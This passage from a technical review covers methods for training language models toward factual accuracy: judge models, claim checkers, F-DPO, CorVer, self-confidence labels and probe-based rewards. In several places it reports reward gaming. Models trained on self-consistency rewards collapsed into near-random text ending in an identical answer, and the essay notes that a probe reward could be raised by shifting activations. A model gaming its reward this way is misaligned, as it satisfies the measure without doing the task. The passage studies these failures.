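Nine judge models then marked free-text answers by 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge and reasoning test. The judges had no answer key and could not look anything up. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the marked models' actual accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen).

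Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 15 language tasks. The larger model gained more when the two had made different mistakes before training. This fits the argument for independent labels, although these labels were answers to classification questions, not preferences between texts.

A judge from another company is only a partial remedy. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This evidence is limited to correlations on multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old, but it is consistent with what Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about errors that a model cannot fix unaided. Sampling the same judge repeatedly or adding similar judges would do little to catch a factual error they all share.

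A judge model can be given sources to read so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT estimated what percentage of the claims in biographies written by InstructGPT were right. Human annotators put the figure at 42.5%. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% from memory and 47.6% with passages from Wikipedia in the prompt. The same model made both estimates, so the improvement came from the passages.

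### How a claim checker works

Huang and Chen give a complete method, and the second sentence of Answer A illustrates each step: "She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, went on to win the 1911 Nobel Prize in Medicine, and discovered polonium and radium."

1. **Split.** A language model breaks the sentence into claims. Here there are three, one about each prize and one about the elements.
2. **Rewrite.** "She went on to win the 1911 Nobel Prize in Medicine" is useless to a search engine that has not seen the rest of the answer. The model rewrites it as "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Medicine".
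3. **Search.** The model writes a query, such as "Marie Curie 1911 Nobel Prize", and a retrieval program returns the three closest passages from a collection of 33 million Wikipedia passages. If necessary, the model writes a second query in the light of what it found.
4. **Judge.** The model reads the claim beside the passages and marks it as supported or not supported. A passage that gives the 1911 prize as Chemistry settles the matter.
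5. **Average.** The score is the share of claims that the passages support.

In the notation of Min and colleagues, the score of an answer $y$ is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}\big[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of claims in the answer, $|\mathcal{A}_y|$ is their number, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of documents. The bracket counts one for a supported claim and zero for any other. If every step works, the scores of Answers A and B match the earlier count by hand, and the checker prefers B. A's assured tone should have little influence, because the model that judges each claim sees only the rewritten claim and the passages.

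The first two steps often cause trouble. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze point out in *DnDScore* that splitting removes context from a claim, which rewriting then restores. For example, the model may expand "She discovered polonium" into "Marie Curie, the Warsaw-born winner of two Nobel Prizes, discovered polonium". The sentence now stands alone, but it again contains three claims, and an error in one could lead the checker to reject all three.

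### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three of the many variants of this procedure recur throughout the literature. Min and colleagues designed the earliest, FActScore, for biographies and checked claims against Wikipedia. FActScore splits one sentence at a time and has no rewriting step, so, according to *VeriFact* (2025), it produces many incomplete claims in which a pronoun refers to nothing.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) adds the rewriting step and checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. It uses the open web instead of Wikipedia. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes up to five rounds of Google Search for each claim, followed by a language model judging the results.

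*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) criticizes the two earlier systems for treating every statement as something that evidence could prove true or false. Its own system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines as descriptions of a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. VeriScore also reads the surrounding sentences while it extracts a claim, which removes the need for a separate rewriting step, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026).

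| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Every claim | Claims that pass a relevance check | Verifiable claims only |
| How claims come to stand alone | No separate step | Rewriting after the split | Context used during extraction |
| Where it looks | Wikipedia | Google Search | A web search engine |
| Possible verdicts | Supported, not supported | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Supported, contradictory, inconclusive |

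The choice can change the score of Answer A, which opens by calling Curie "one of the greatest scientists in history." VeriScore should ignore this as an opinion and leave A at 60%. FActScore would count it as a sixth claim, so A would score 50% if the passages contain no such praise and 67% if one of them does, although its factual accuracy is the same. SAFE's relevance check does not solve this, since praise of Curie is relevant to her biography. Song and colleagues also argue that this check throws out many claims that the system could have verified.

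### Missing, wrong and conflicting documents

A verdict of "supported" describes how a claim compares with the documents it was checked against. Huang and Chen say plainly that their system's labels record whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether it is true everywhere. The difference matters most when the documents don't address the claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by Perplexity AI, a search-based assistant, that their human annotators had marked as unsupported. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were marked unsupported because a page did not mention something that it should have mentioned if it were true. One of these was the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her page and the film's page did not mention each other.

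It is reasonable to infer that a claim is false because Wikipedia doesn't mention it when the subject is a film star with a thorough page. But the page for a local politician or a new drug may be short, so a checker would label true claims as errors when the source omits them. Training on those labels would teach a model to avoid subjects that Wikipedia covers badly. VeriScore's "inconclusive" verdict at least separates claims that the evidence doesn't settle from claims that it contradicts, but a score that counts only supported claims loses this distinction.

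Another of the 30 statements concerned the film *Kick*. One part of Wikipedia listed a single directing award for it, while another mentioned several and cited a news article that did not support this. A checker's verdict on such a claim depends on which passage the search returns first. Min and colleagues assume that the documents do not conflict and that nobody could dispute whether they support a claim. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there, and they warn against using the score for nuanced or debatable matters. They also assume that every claim has equal weight, so Answer B's error of one year counts as much as a wrong dose would in a medical answer.

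Even when the right document exists, the checker may not read enough of it. Search engines return short snippets, which may leave out the sentence that settles the question. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a system called FaStFact that collects longer passages from each document for this reason. To save time, FaStFact also skips the search for claims its model is already confident about. This brings back the weakness of the judge model, because models tend to be confident about widely shared misconceptions.

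### Turning scores into training data

The simplest way to use a checker is to rank several answers to the same prompt by score, as Tian and colleagues did. Huang and Chen instead label each answer separately, as chosen or rejected, by comparing its score with a fixed threshold. This works because their training method, an extension of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each answer rather than pairs of answers. After each round of training, they draw new answers from the model and check those too, so that the labels cover the answers it now gives.

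So as not to favour very short answers, they apply the threshold to a combined score that also rewards quantity. VeriScore has a similar one, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out. If an answer makes $|\mathcal{A}|$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|\mathcal{A}|}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of supported claims, and $R$ compares their number with $K$, the number of correct claims that a good answer should contain. With $K = 5$, Answer A scores 0.60 and Answer B 0.67. The one-line biography "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" drops from a perfect score to 0.33. Choosing $K$ requires judging how much readers want to know, so a label about facts again depends a little on preference.

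### Correcting existing preference labels

A developer who already owns a large set of preference pairs may not want to start again. In January 2026, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, proposed a way to repair such a set, which they call F-DPO. Each answer receives one extra label, $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains an error. If the preferred answer has an error and the rejected one does not, the method swaps them. It then trains with a modified DPO loss:

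$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l) - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\Big]$$

After the swaps, $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$ is 1 if only the rejected answer has an error and 0 if both answers have the same label. When it is 0, the formula is ordinary DPO. The number $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight the pairs with $\Delta h = 1$ receive, and the researchers recommend 100. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the last term subtracts 10 for these pairs, which keeps the push on each pair close to full strength until the gap between its two $s$ values approaches 10.

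The method is easy to add, but a single yes-or-no label is crude. Answers A and B both contain an error, so both have $h = 1$ and F-DPO would not swap them. If an annotator had preferred A for its confident tone, training would still favour A. F-DPO would make the swap only if B gave the correct year of death.

Chaduvula and colleagues started from about 80,000 public preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the factual labels without looking anything up. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. The final balanced set had 45,000 pairs. They tested the method on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10, and an answer below 5 counted as a hallucination (a made-up or false statement). The last two columns come from AlpacaEval, a separate set of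 general prompts.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
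| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO raised the error rate in five of the seven models, which suggests that ordinary preference labels can add errors. Tian and colleagues' comparison did not settle that question. The added and rebalanced pairs may have made the effect larger.

F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, often by a wide margin. Gemma-2-2B ended up worse than it was before training, so the improvement over the untrained models was not quite as consistent as Chaduvula and colleagues say. On AlpacaEval the rate fell in four models and rose slightly in the other three, but most of the rates were already so low that there was little room to improve.

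The larger worry is that GPT-4o-mini both made the labels and graded the results. If it labelled a false claim as true, training would push the models towards that claim, and GPT-4o-mini would then grade them higher for making it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and report that its grades had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. Their examples show that the grades depend on more than truth. When a user asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption, the model trained with ordinary DPO complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality because the response "promotes illegal and unethical actions". A refusal earned 9. Refusing may be the better response, but that doesn't affect whether the statements in it are true.

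The results on TruthfulQA avoid this problem because the multiple-choice questions have an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B chose the single correct option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. Supervised training on factually correct answers lowered the figure to 39.3%. In this case, training with labels led to higher accuracy than the imitation that Sharma and colleagues favour. However, their training answers came from a much stronger model and these did not, so the comparison only partly tests their approach.

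### Rewards from word counts

A full claim check for every new answer makes reinforcement learning slow. In May 2026, Fan, Hao and colleagues presented CorVer, which replaces the reading of documents with counting. For each sentence, a very small model picks out a subject and an object, such as "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw". An index of Wikipedia then returns the number of places where these words occur close together. The sentence earns a reward according to the count:

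| Times the words occur together | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

The idea is that things often mentioned together are probably connected in fact. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The count is informative but noisy, so CorVer adds a larger check on the whole answer, using a simple text match to compare the model's final answer with the known answer to each training question.

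After this training, six models answered more questions correctly on all five test sets. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. With either reward alone, it rose to about 32.5%, so the counts improved accuracy beyond what the answer key achieved by itself. Training took about a tenth to a fifth as long as with four rival methods, most of which use a language model or a similar checker to judge sentences. Because the counts come from documents, they do not depend on a judge recalling the facts correctly.

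They do depend on a crude idea of what a fact is. CorVer ignores the relation between subject and object, so "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie died in Warsaw" get the same reward, although the second is false. A true statement about an obscure person may get a penalty because few pages mention it. Checking the final answer against a known one can correct for this in short factual questions, but a biography has no single final answer to check.

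The main result also measures how many questions a model gets right, not how many false statements it makes. CorVer penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer, so a model that is unsure loses nothing by guessing. In a separate test of the reasoning that Llama-3.2-3B wrote before its answers, the share of supported claims rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%.

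## The case for the model's own confidence

A language model usually repeats a well-known fact every time someone asks for it, but its answers tend to vary when it has to guess. If a developer asks a model 20 times where Marie Curie was born and 18 of the answers are "Warsaw", Warsaw is probably right. If the 20 answers name six different cities, any one of them is probably wrong. A self-confidence score uses this pattern to estimate whether an answer is correct without a fact-check.

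A score based on the model's own confidence needs neither annotators nor reference documents. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that fields such as IT support, medicine and law often lack suitable reference collections, and that sending sensitive text to another company's model creates a privacy risk. The score also reflects the confidence of the model being trained, so it can show that the model was guessing even when its answer was correct.

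The premise holds well for base models, which have only been through pre-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 70% of the questions where its most common answer makes up 70% of the samples. Base models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

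Nobody trained language models to match their confidence to their accuracy, but there is a plausible reason why they do. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by moving some probability away from the answers it rates most likely, and pre-training would probably lead to such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues proved parts of this argument and left other parts as conjecture. The argument holds only if the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing.

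### FactTune step by step

Tian and colleagues turned this kind of confidence into preference labels in 2023, with a method called FactTune:

1. **Extract.** GPT-3.5 splits an answer into claims, as in a claim checker.
2. **Ask.** GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question that tests it. The question must allow only one kind of answer. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" is too loose, because a model might divide its answers between "cello" and "basketball" without any doubt about the instrument.
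3. **Sample.** A language model answers the question 20 times.
4. **Group.** A simple program puts two answers in the same group if they contain the same words, ignoring minor ones such as "the".
5. **Score.** The claim's score is the largest group's share of the 20 answers.
6. **Average.** The mean score of all the claims is the score of the whole answer. In each pair, the answer with the higher score gets the preference label.

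If the groups for claim $a$ have sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, then

$$c(a) = \frac{\max_k n_k}{20}, \qquad f_{\text{conf}}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} c(a)$$

The second formula is the claim checker's score with confidence in place of a verdict of "supported".

Answer A's claim that Curie was born in Kraków becomes the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" Suppose that 18 samples give Warsaw, one gives Kraków and one gives Paris. The claim scores 0.9 because the largest group has 18 of the 20 answers, even though the claim is false and 19 of the answers contradict it. Any other birthplace, including Warsaw, would get the same score, because the method doesn't use the claim's wording after the second step. The score measures how certain the model is about the question, not whether its answers support the claim. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism. Counting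 only the samples that agree with the claim would fix this, giving Kraków 0.05 and Warsaw 0.9.

The method can still work because a model that is this sure of Warsaw will write Warsaw in most of its biographies. Its claims are therefore usually true on questions it answers consistently. But two biographies that differ only in the birthplace get the same score, so the pair yields no label. Training on the labels therefore cannot directly make the model prefer Warsaw to Kraków, though it can change which subjects the model mentions. Suppose the model is asked repeatedly for the year of Curie's death and the most common answer appears only eight times. Any date of death then scores 0.4 and pulls down the average, so training favours biographies that leave the date out.

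### Self-confidence against Wikipedia

Tian and colleagues compared these labels with labels from a claim checker that used Wikipedia. They trained separate copies of Llama 2 and tested them on prompts about 59 people and 50 medical conditions outside the training set. The first row of the table shows the starting model, which had already had supervised training on the same kinds of prompt. The first two numbers in each cell are the average numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer.

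| Training | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training alone | 12.19 correct, 5.19 wrong (70.1%) | 11.75 correct, 6.75 wrong (63.5%) |
| Human preference labels (Llama-2-chat) | 19.03 correct, 6.41 wrong (74.8%) | 9.63 correct, 5.50 wrong (63.6%) |
| Self-confidence labels | 11.31 correct, 2.06 wrong (84.6%) | 11.41 correct, 4.80 wrong (70.4%) |
| Wikipedia-checked labels | 17.06 correct, 2.00 wrong (89.5%) | 12.53 correct, 3.47 wrong (78.3%) |

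Training on self-confidence labels improved accuracy over supervised training alone. The gain was about three quarters of that from Wikipedia-checked labels for biographies, and just under half for medical answers. In biographies, self-confidence labels removed 60% of the wrong claims but also a few correct ones, while the checked labels added almost five correct claims per biography. This roughly fits the idea that self-confidence labels mainly teach a model which subjects to avoid.

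Llama-2-chat, which Meta had not trained for these two tasks, had a higher error rate than the self-confidence model, but its biographies contained far more correct claims.

Other runs were less encouraging. When the researchers trained the older Llama 1 on self-confidence labels, the share of correct claims in its biographies rose from 56.8% to 78.3%. The share in its medical answers rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%, and the number of wrong claims in them went up. Training Llama-2-chat further on these labels also clearly improved biographies (74.8% to 81.2%) but hardly improved medical answers (63.6% to 64.5%).

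FactTune also relied on other models more than its description suggests. The 20 answers always came from Llama 1, even when the model in training was Llama 2, so the best results used an older model's confidence. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and wrote the questions. In a variant without GPT-3.5, the researchers resampled the names in each biography instead of asking questions about claims, and accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.0% with GPT-3.5. The two variants tied on medical answers. However, biographies were more accurate when the researchers used the simple word match instead of GPT-3.5 to group equivalent answers.

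An automatic checker that consulted Wikipedia graded all these results. The same kind of checker had produced the Wikipedia-based labels, so the test may overstate their benefit. Tian and colleagues therefore hired people to count errors using the relevant Wikipedia article. By their count, training Llama 1 on the Wikipedia-based labels raised accuracy from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers. The annotators did not examine the models trained on self-confidence labels. Those models had less opportunity to exploit the automatic checker's mistakes, but it is the only evidence for their gains.

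### Counting the answers that agree with a claim

Chen and colleagues designed a score that depends on the claim and does not need GPT-3.5. They draw 30 answers to each prompt and treat every sentence as one claim. A small language program then groups sentences of similar meaning from all 30 answers. A sentence adds a point to its answer's score if its group has at least two members and subtracts a point if it stands alone. They then train the model with DPO, using the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

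If only one of the 30 biographies gives Kraków as Curie's birthplace, that sentence should now lower its answer's score by one point. This assumes that the program distinguishes Kraków from Warsaw, which is uncertain because it compares the general meaning of sentences, and these may differ by a single word. The threshold is also low, so if a second biography makes the same mistake, the sentence raises the score instead.

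The researchers compared their labels with the checked labels from Huang and Chen's method. Both methods used training prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. The table gives the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with the average number of claims per answer in brackets.

| Model and test | Before training | Checked labels | Self-confidence labels |
|---|---|---|---|
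| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8% (121) | 83.3% (120) | 82.1% (144) |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% (61) | 57.1% (57) | 58.0% (68) |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0% (90) | 81.2% (114) | 84.6% (71) |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7% (88) | 47.1% (101) | 51.8% (67) |

Self-confidence labels scored higher in three of the four rows, and by an average of 1.95 points over all four. Phi-3 had the larger gains, but its answers became much shorter. On LongFact, they had about 60 supported claims after self-confidence training and about 92 after training on checked labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that Phi-3's sentences matched each other less often, so shorter answers lost fewer points. The Llama 3 differences are smaller but more convincing, because accuracy was similar and the answers contained more supported claims. The two methods also used different training algorithms, DPO and an extension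 of KTO, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

### Asking the model whether a claim is true

A developer can also skip the repeated sampling and ask the model directly whether an answer is true. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "A. True" or "B. False", and used the probability the model assigned to "A" as the score. Because this method scores the proposed answer itself, "Kraków" can score badly however settled the question is.

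The method depends on models being better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. That was true of Llama-2-7B on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. It chose the correct option 54.3% of the time when asked directly, but the option it scored highest in self-evaluation was correct 65.0% of the time. On medical exam questions self-evaluation didn't help, with 29.7% correct against 30.7%.

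The model was also overconfident about its own answers, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it to judge them. They sampled its answers to tens of thousands of questions from Wikipedia and from multiple-choice tests, compared each one with the known answer, and trained the model to label it as true or false accordingly. They then used the model's verdicts to make preference pairs. These are the results for Llama-2-7B's biographies:

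| Labels used in training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
| FactTune's self-confidence score | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7% |
| Self-evaluation | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
| Self-evaluation after training on known answers | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

FactTune gained only about two points here, far less than in the original experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer training prompts. Their own best version gained six points, but its biographies were longer and so contained more wrong claims than the untrained model's. It also relied on known answers, an outside source of truth, although nobody labelled the biographies.

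### Rewards from inside the model

A model's internal calculations may contain information that its written verdict doesn't reflect. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns its input into its next word. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether a claim is true.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests probes in supervised training rather than preference training. Models wrote biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, and the researchers removed doubtful claims before training the models on what remained. In one version a probe selected the claims to remove, and in the other a checker selected them by comparing the claims with a reference document. Training on the probe-filtered text led to equal or better accuracy for all three models in all three subjects. After training, 76.6% of the claims in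 Mistral-7B's biographies were correct with the probe and 69.5% with the documents, although the document-filtered training text contained fewer errors.

The gains came with a large loss of detail. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to write 29% of them. Shorter text explains part of the improvement, since keeping the same number of claims at random gave 53.4%, compared with 29.6% before training. The probe had also learned from the document checker's verdicts on 250 other people, so it did not rely on the model's activations alone.

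Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, applied probes to reinforcement learning in *Features as Rewards*. Gemma-3-12B answered factual questions, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to mark which claims were false. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those marks. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma is prompted to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes estimate whether the withdrawal or correction solved the problem, and their estimate contributes to the reward, so Gemini doesn't have to check every new attempt during training.

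Prasad and colleagues report that the final system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors in its first draft | 10 |
| Earlier corrections in the text lead to fewer errors later on | 35 |
| The corrections themselves remove errors | 13 |

Only the first part is comparable with FactTune's results, because the other two require running the probes while people use the model. The total also relied on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. An untrained Gemma with the same probes and with corrections in its text achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The ten-point gain from training seems genuine in that the trained model made as many claims as before, about 63 per answer.

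The probes were more accurate than Gemma's written ratings at assessing its corrections, and picked the best of 256 candidates nearly 15 percentage points more often. Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's activations contain information it cannot express in writing. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma's written ratings were not, so some of the advantage may come from Gemini, which also graded the final results. The method is best understood as a mixture of self-confidence and claim checking.

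Rewarding a model for what a probe finds in its activations might train it to change those activations in ways that raise the probe's score without improving the answers. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by computing the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a related precaution, in which the small model that scores internal signals stays fixed during training. A student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), suggests that the risk is real. Their probe identified correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly, but adding it to the reward made a small model's performance collapse.

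### Confident misconceptions

A model's confidence fails most clearly as a guide to accuracy when the model has learned something false and repeats it every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in 15 further samples. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, comparing samples will fail to reveal a growing share of the remaining errors.

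The researchers then tested how well several methods separate wrong answers from right ones. The figures below are the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 50%. Each range covers four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 82–92% | 36–54% |
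| Asking the model "true or false?" | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| The same probe plus one on another model | 89–98% | 81–93% |

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled, agreement between its answers does no better than chance at detecting the error. It sometimes does worse, because these wrong answers agree perfectly while some of the right ones do not. Probes lose less accuracy on these errors, but they need labelled examples.

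Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, Llama-2-7B's self-evaluation scored the correct answer higher than a random wrong one only 51% of the time. Training the model on known answers raised this to 59%.

Models also make confident errors when they have the right answer available. *HACK* (2025) reports that 9% to 43% of errors on facts a model could demonstrably recall came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that existing remedies do little against these confident errors.

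Reinforcement learning can make such an error almost permanent. Suppose that a model answers "Kraków" 60% of the time and "Warsaw" 40%, and that the reward is 1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 otherwise. The reinforcement learning objective given earlier is highest when each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to one:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{Kraków})}{\pi_\theta(\text{Warsaw})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\, e^{1/\beta}$$

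With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of Kraków rise from 3:2 to about 33,000:1. If Warsaw had started with 60%, the same calculation would have made the model almost always right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that majority-vote rewards push the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

FactTune's labels work slightly differently, because they give Kraków and Warsaw the same score. If the model were sure of Kraków, the labels would favour biographies that mention a birthplace, and nearly all of those would get it wrong.

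Another model can catch many of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer to a question every time, Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6% of those questions. This is compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that capable models make similar mistakes, because that finding describes a general tendency, while Tan and colleagues counted only cases in which both models repeated the same error in every sample. The Llama model was also five times as large and may have known more of the answers.

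### Calibration after preference training

Preference training can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy on which the scores depend. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models that were well calibrated after pre-training were no longer reliably so after developers turned them into assistants. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) offers an explanation of why this happens with DPO. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers widens, whether or not those probabilities match how often such answers are right, so the model can become more and more certain of the answers the labels prefer.

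Overconfidence does limited damage to preference labels, because they only require the right order. Suppose a model starts out 90% confident on questions where it is right 90% of the time and 60% confident where it is right 60% of the time. If training raises its confidence to 99% and 90%, the model is overconfident, but the score still ranks the two kinds of claim correctly. If confidence rises to 99.9% and 99%, however, all 20 samples will agree 98% and 82% of the time respectively, so most claims will tie. A developer could then draw more samples, or take them from the base model. Tian and colleagues' use of Llama 1 for every confidence score is easier to defend as a way to avoid such ties than as a test of self-knowledge. The damage need not be severe even after assistant training, since Chen and colleagues got useful labels from two models that had already been through it.

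Written reasoning causes a similar problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. Their theory predicts this, because a model that has yet to work out its answer cannot estimate how its answers will be distributed. Many current models reason this way by default, so the favourable results for short direct answers may not carry over to them.

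Developers can try to restore the link between a model's confidence and its correctness through further training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes one reward for correct answers and another that makes agreement among the model's sampled answers track correctness. The method compares the samples with known answers, so it gives up the main practical advantage of using the model's own confidence, which is not needing those answers.

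### Repeated training on the model's own answers

FactTune and the method from Chen and colleagues both calculate all their labels before preference training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model's latest answers can supply the reward at every step, so errors can build up. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to a problem, and every solution with the most common final answer earned a reward.

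Early in training, the model improved about as fast as one whose rewards came from the true answers, and its accuracy on new problems roughly doubled. On the hardest training set, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Its output became nearly random text, followed by a final answer that was almost the same for every problem. This earned the maximum reward, since identical answers always agree. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on science questions correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0, as it did for an unrelated question about a spinning wheel.

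Other forms of confidence reward show the same rise and fall. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for assigning high probabilities to their own words. Base models generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level, while models that already had instruction training gained little. Much of the early improvement came from following the required answer format, not from better reasoning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that every self-derived reward tested eventually led to collapse, and that training strengthens a model's initial preference on a problem instead of correcting it.

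Almost all of this evidence comes from problems with a single final answer. A model trained to write biographies could drift towards statements that every sample contains, such as "Marie Curie was a scientist", even though a biography has no final answer to replace with 0. No study cited here has tested this over hundreds of training steps.

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues suggest monitoring accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, which again requires some outside labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes alternatives, such as discarding uncertain majority answers and intervening when the correct answer begins to disappear from the samples. These methods reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective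 Internal Feedback* (2026) proposes using confidence only for selected comparisons and reports better results than earlier methods of this kind. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without outside labels works. The paper's analysis suggests that individual wrong votes may do little harm if their effects cancel out over a batch of problems. A misconception that shifts many answers in the same direction would not cancel out.

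## The case for marking sentences instead of ranking whole answers

A label for a whole answer rewards or penalises every claim in it, whoever or whatever produced the label. Suppose a claim checker correctly prefers Answer B to Answer A. DPO then makes all of B more likely relative to all of A. This encourages B's false claim that Marie Curie died in 1935 and discourages three true claims in A: her birth year, her physics prize and her discovery of polonium and radium. Training therefore pushes four of the nine claims in the two answers in the wrong direction.

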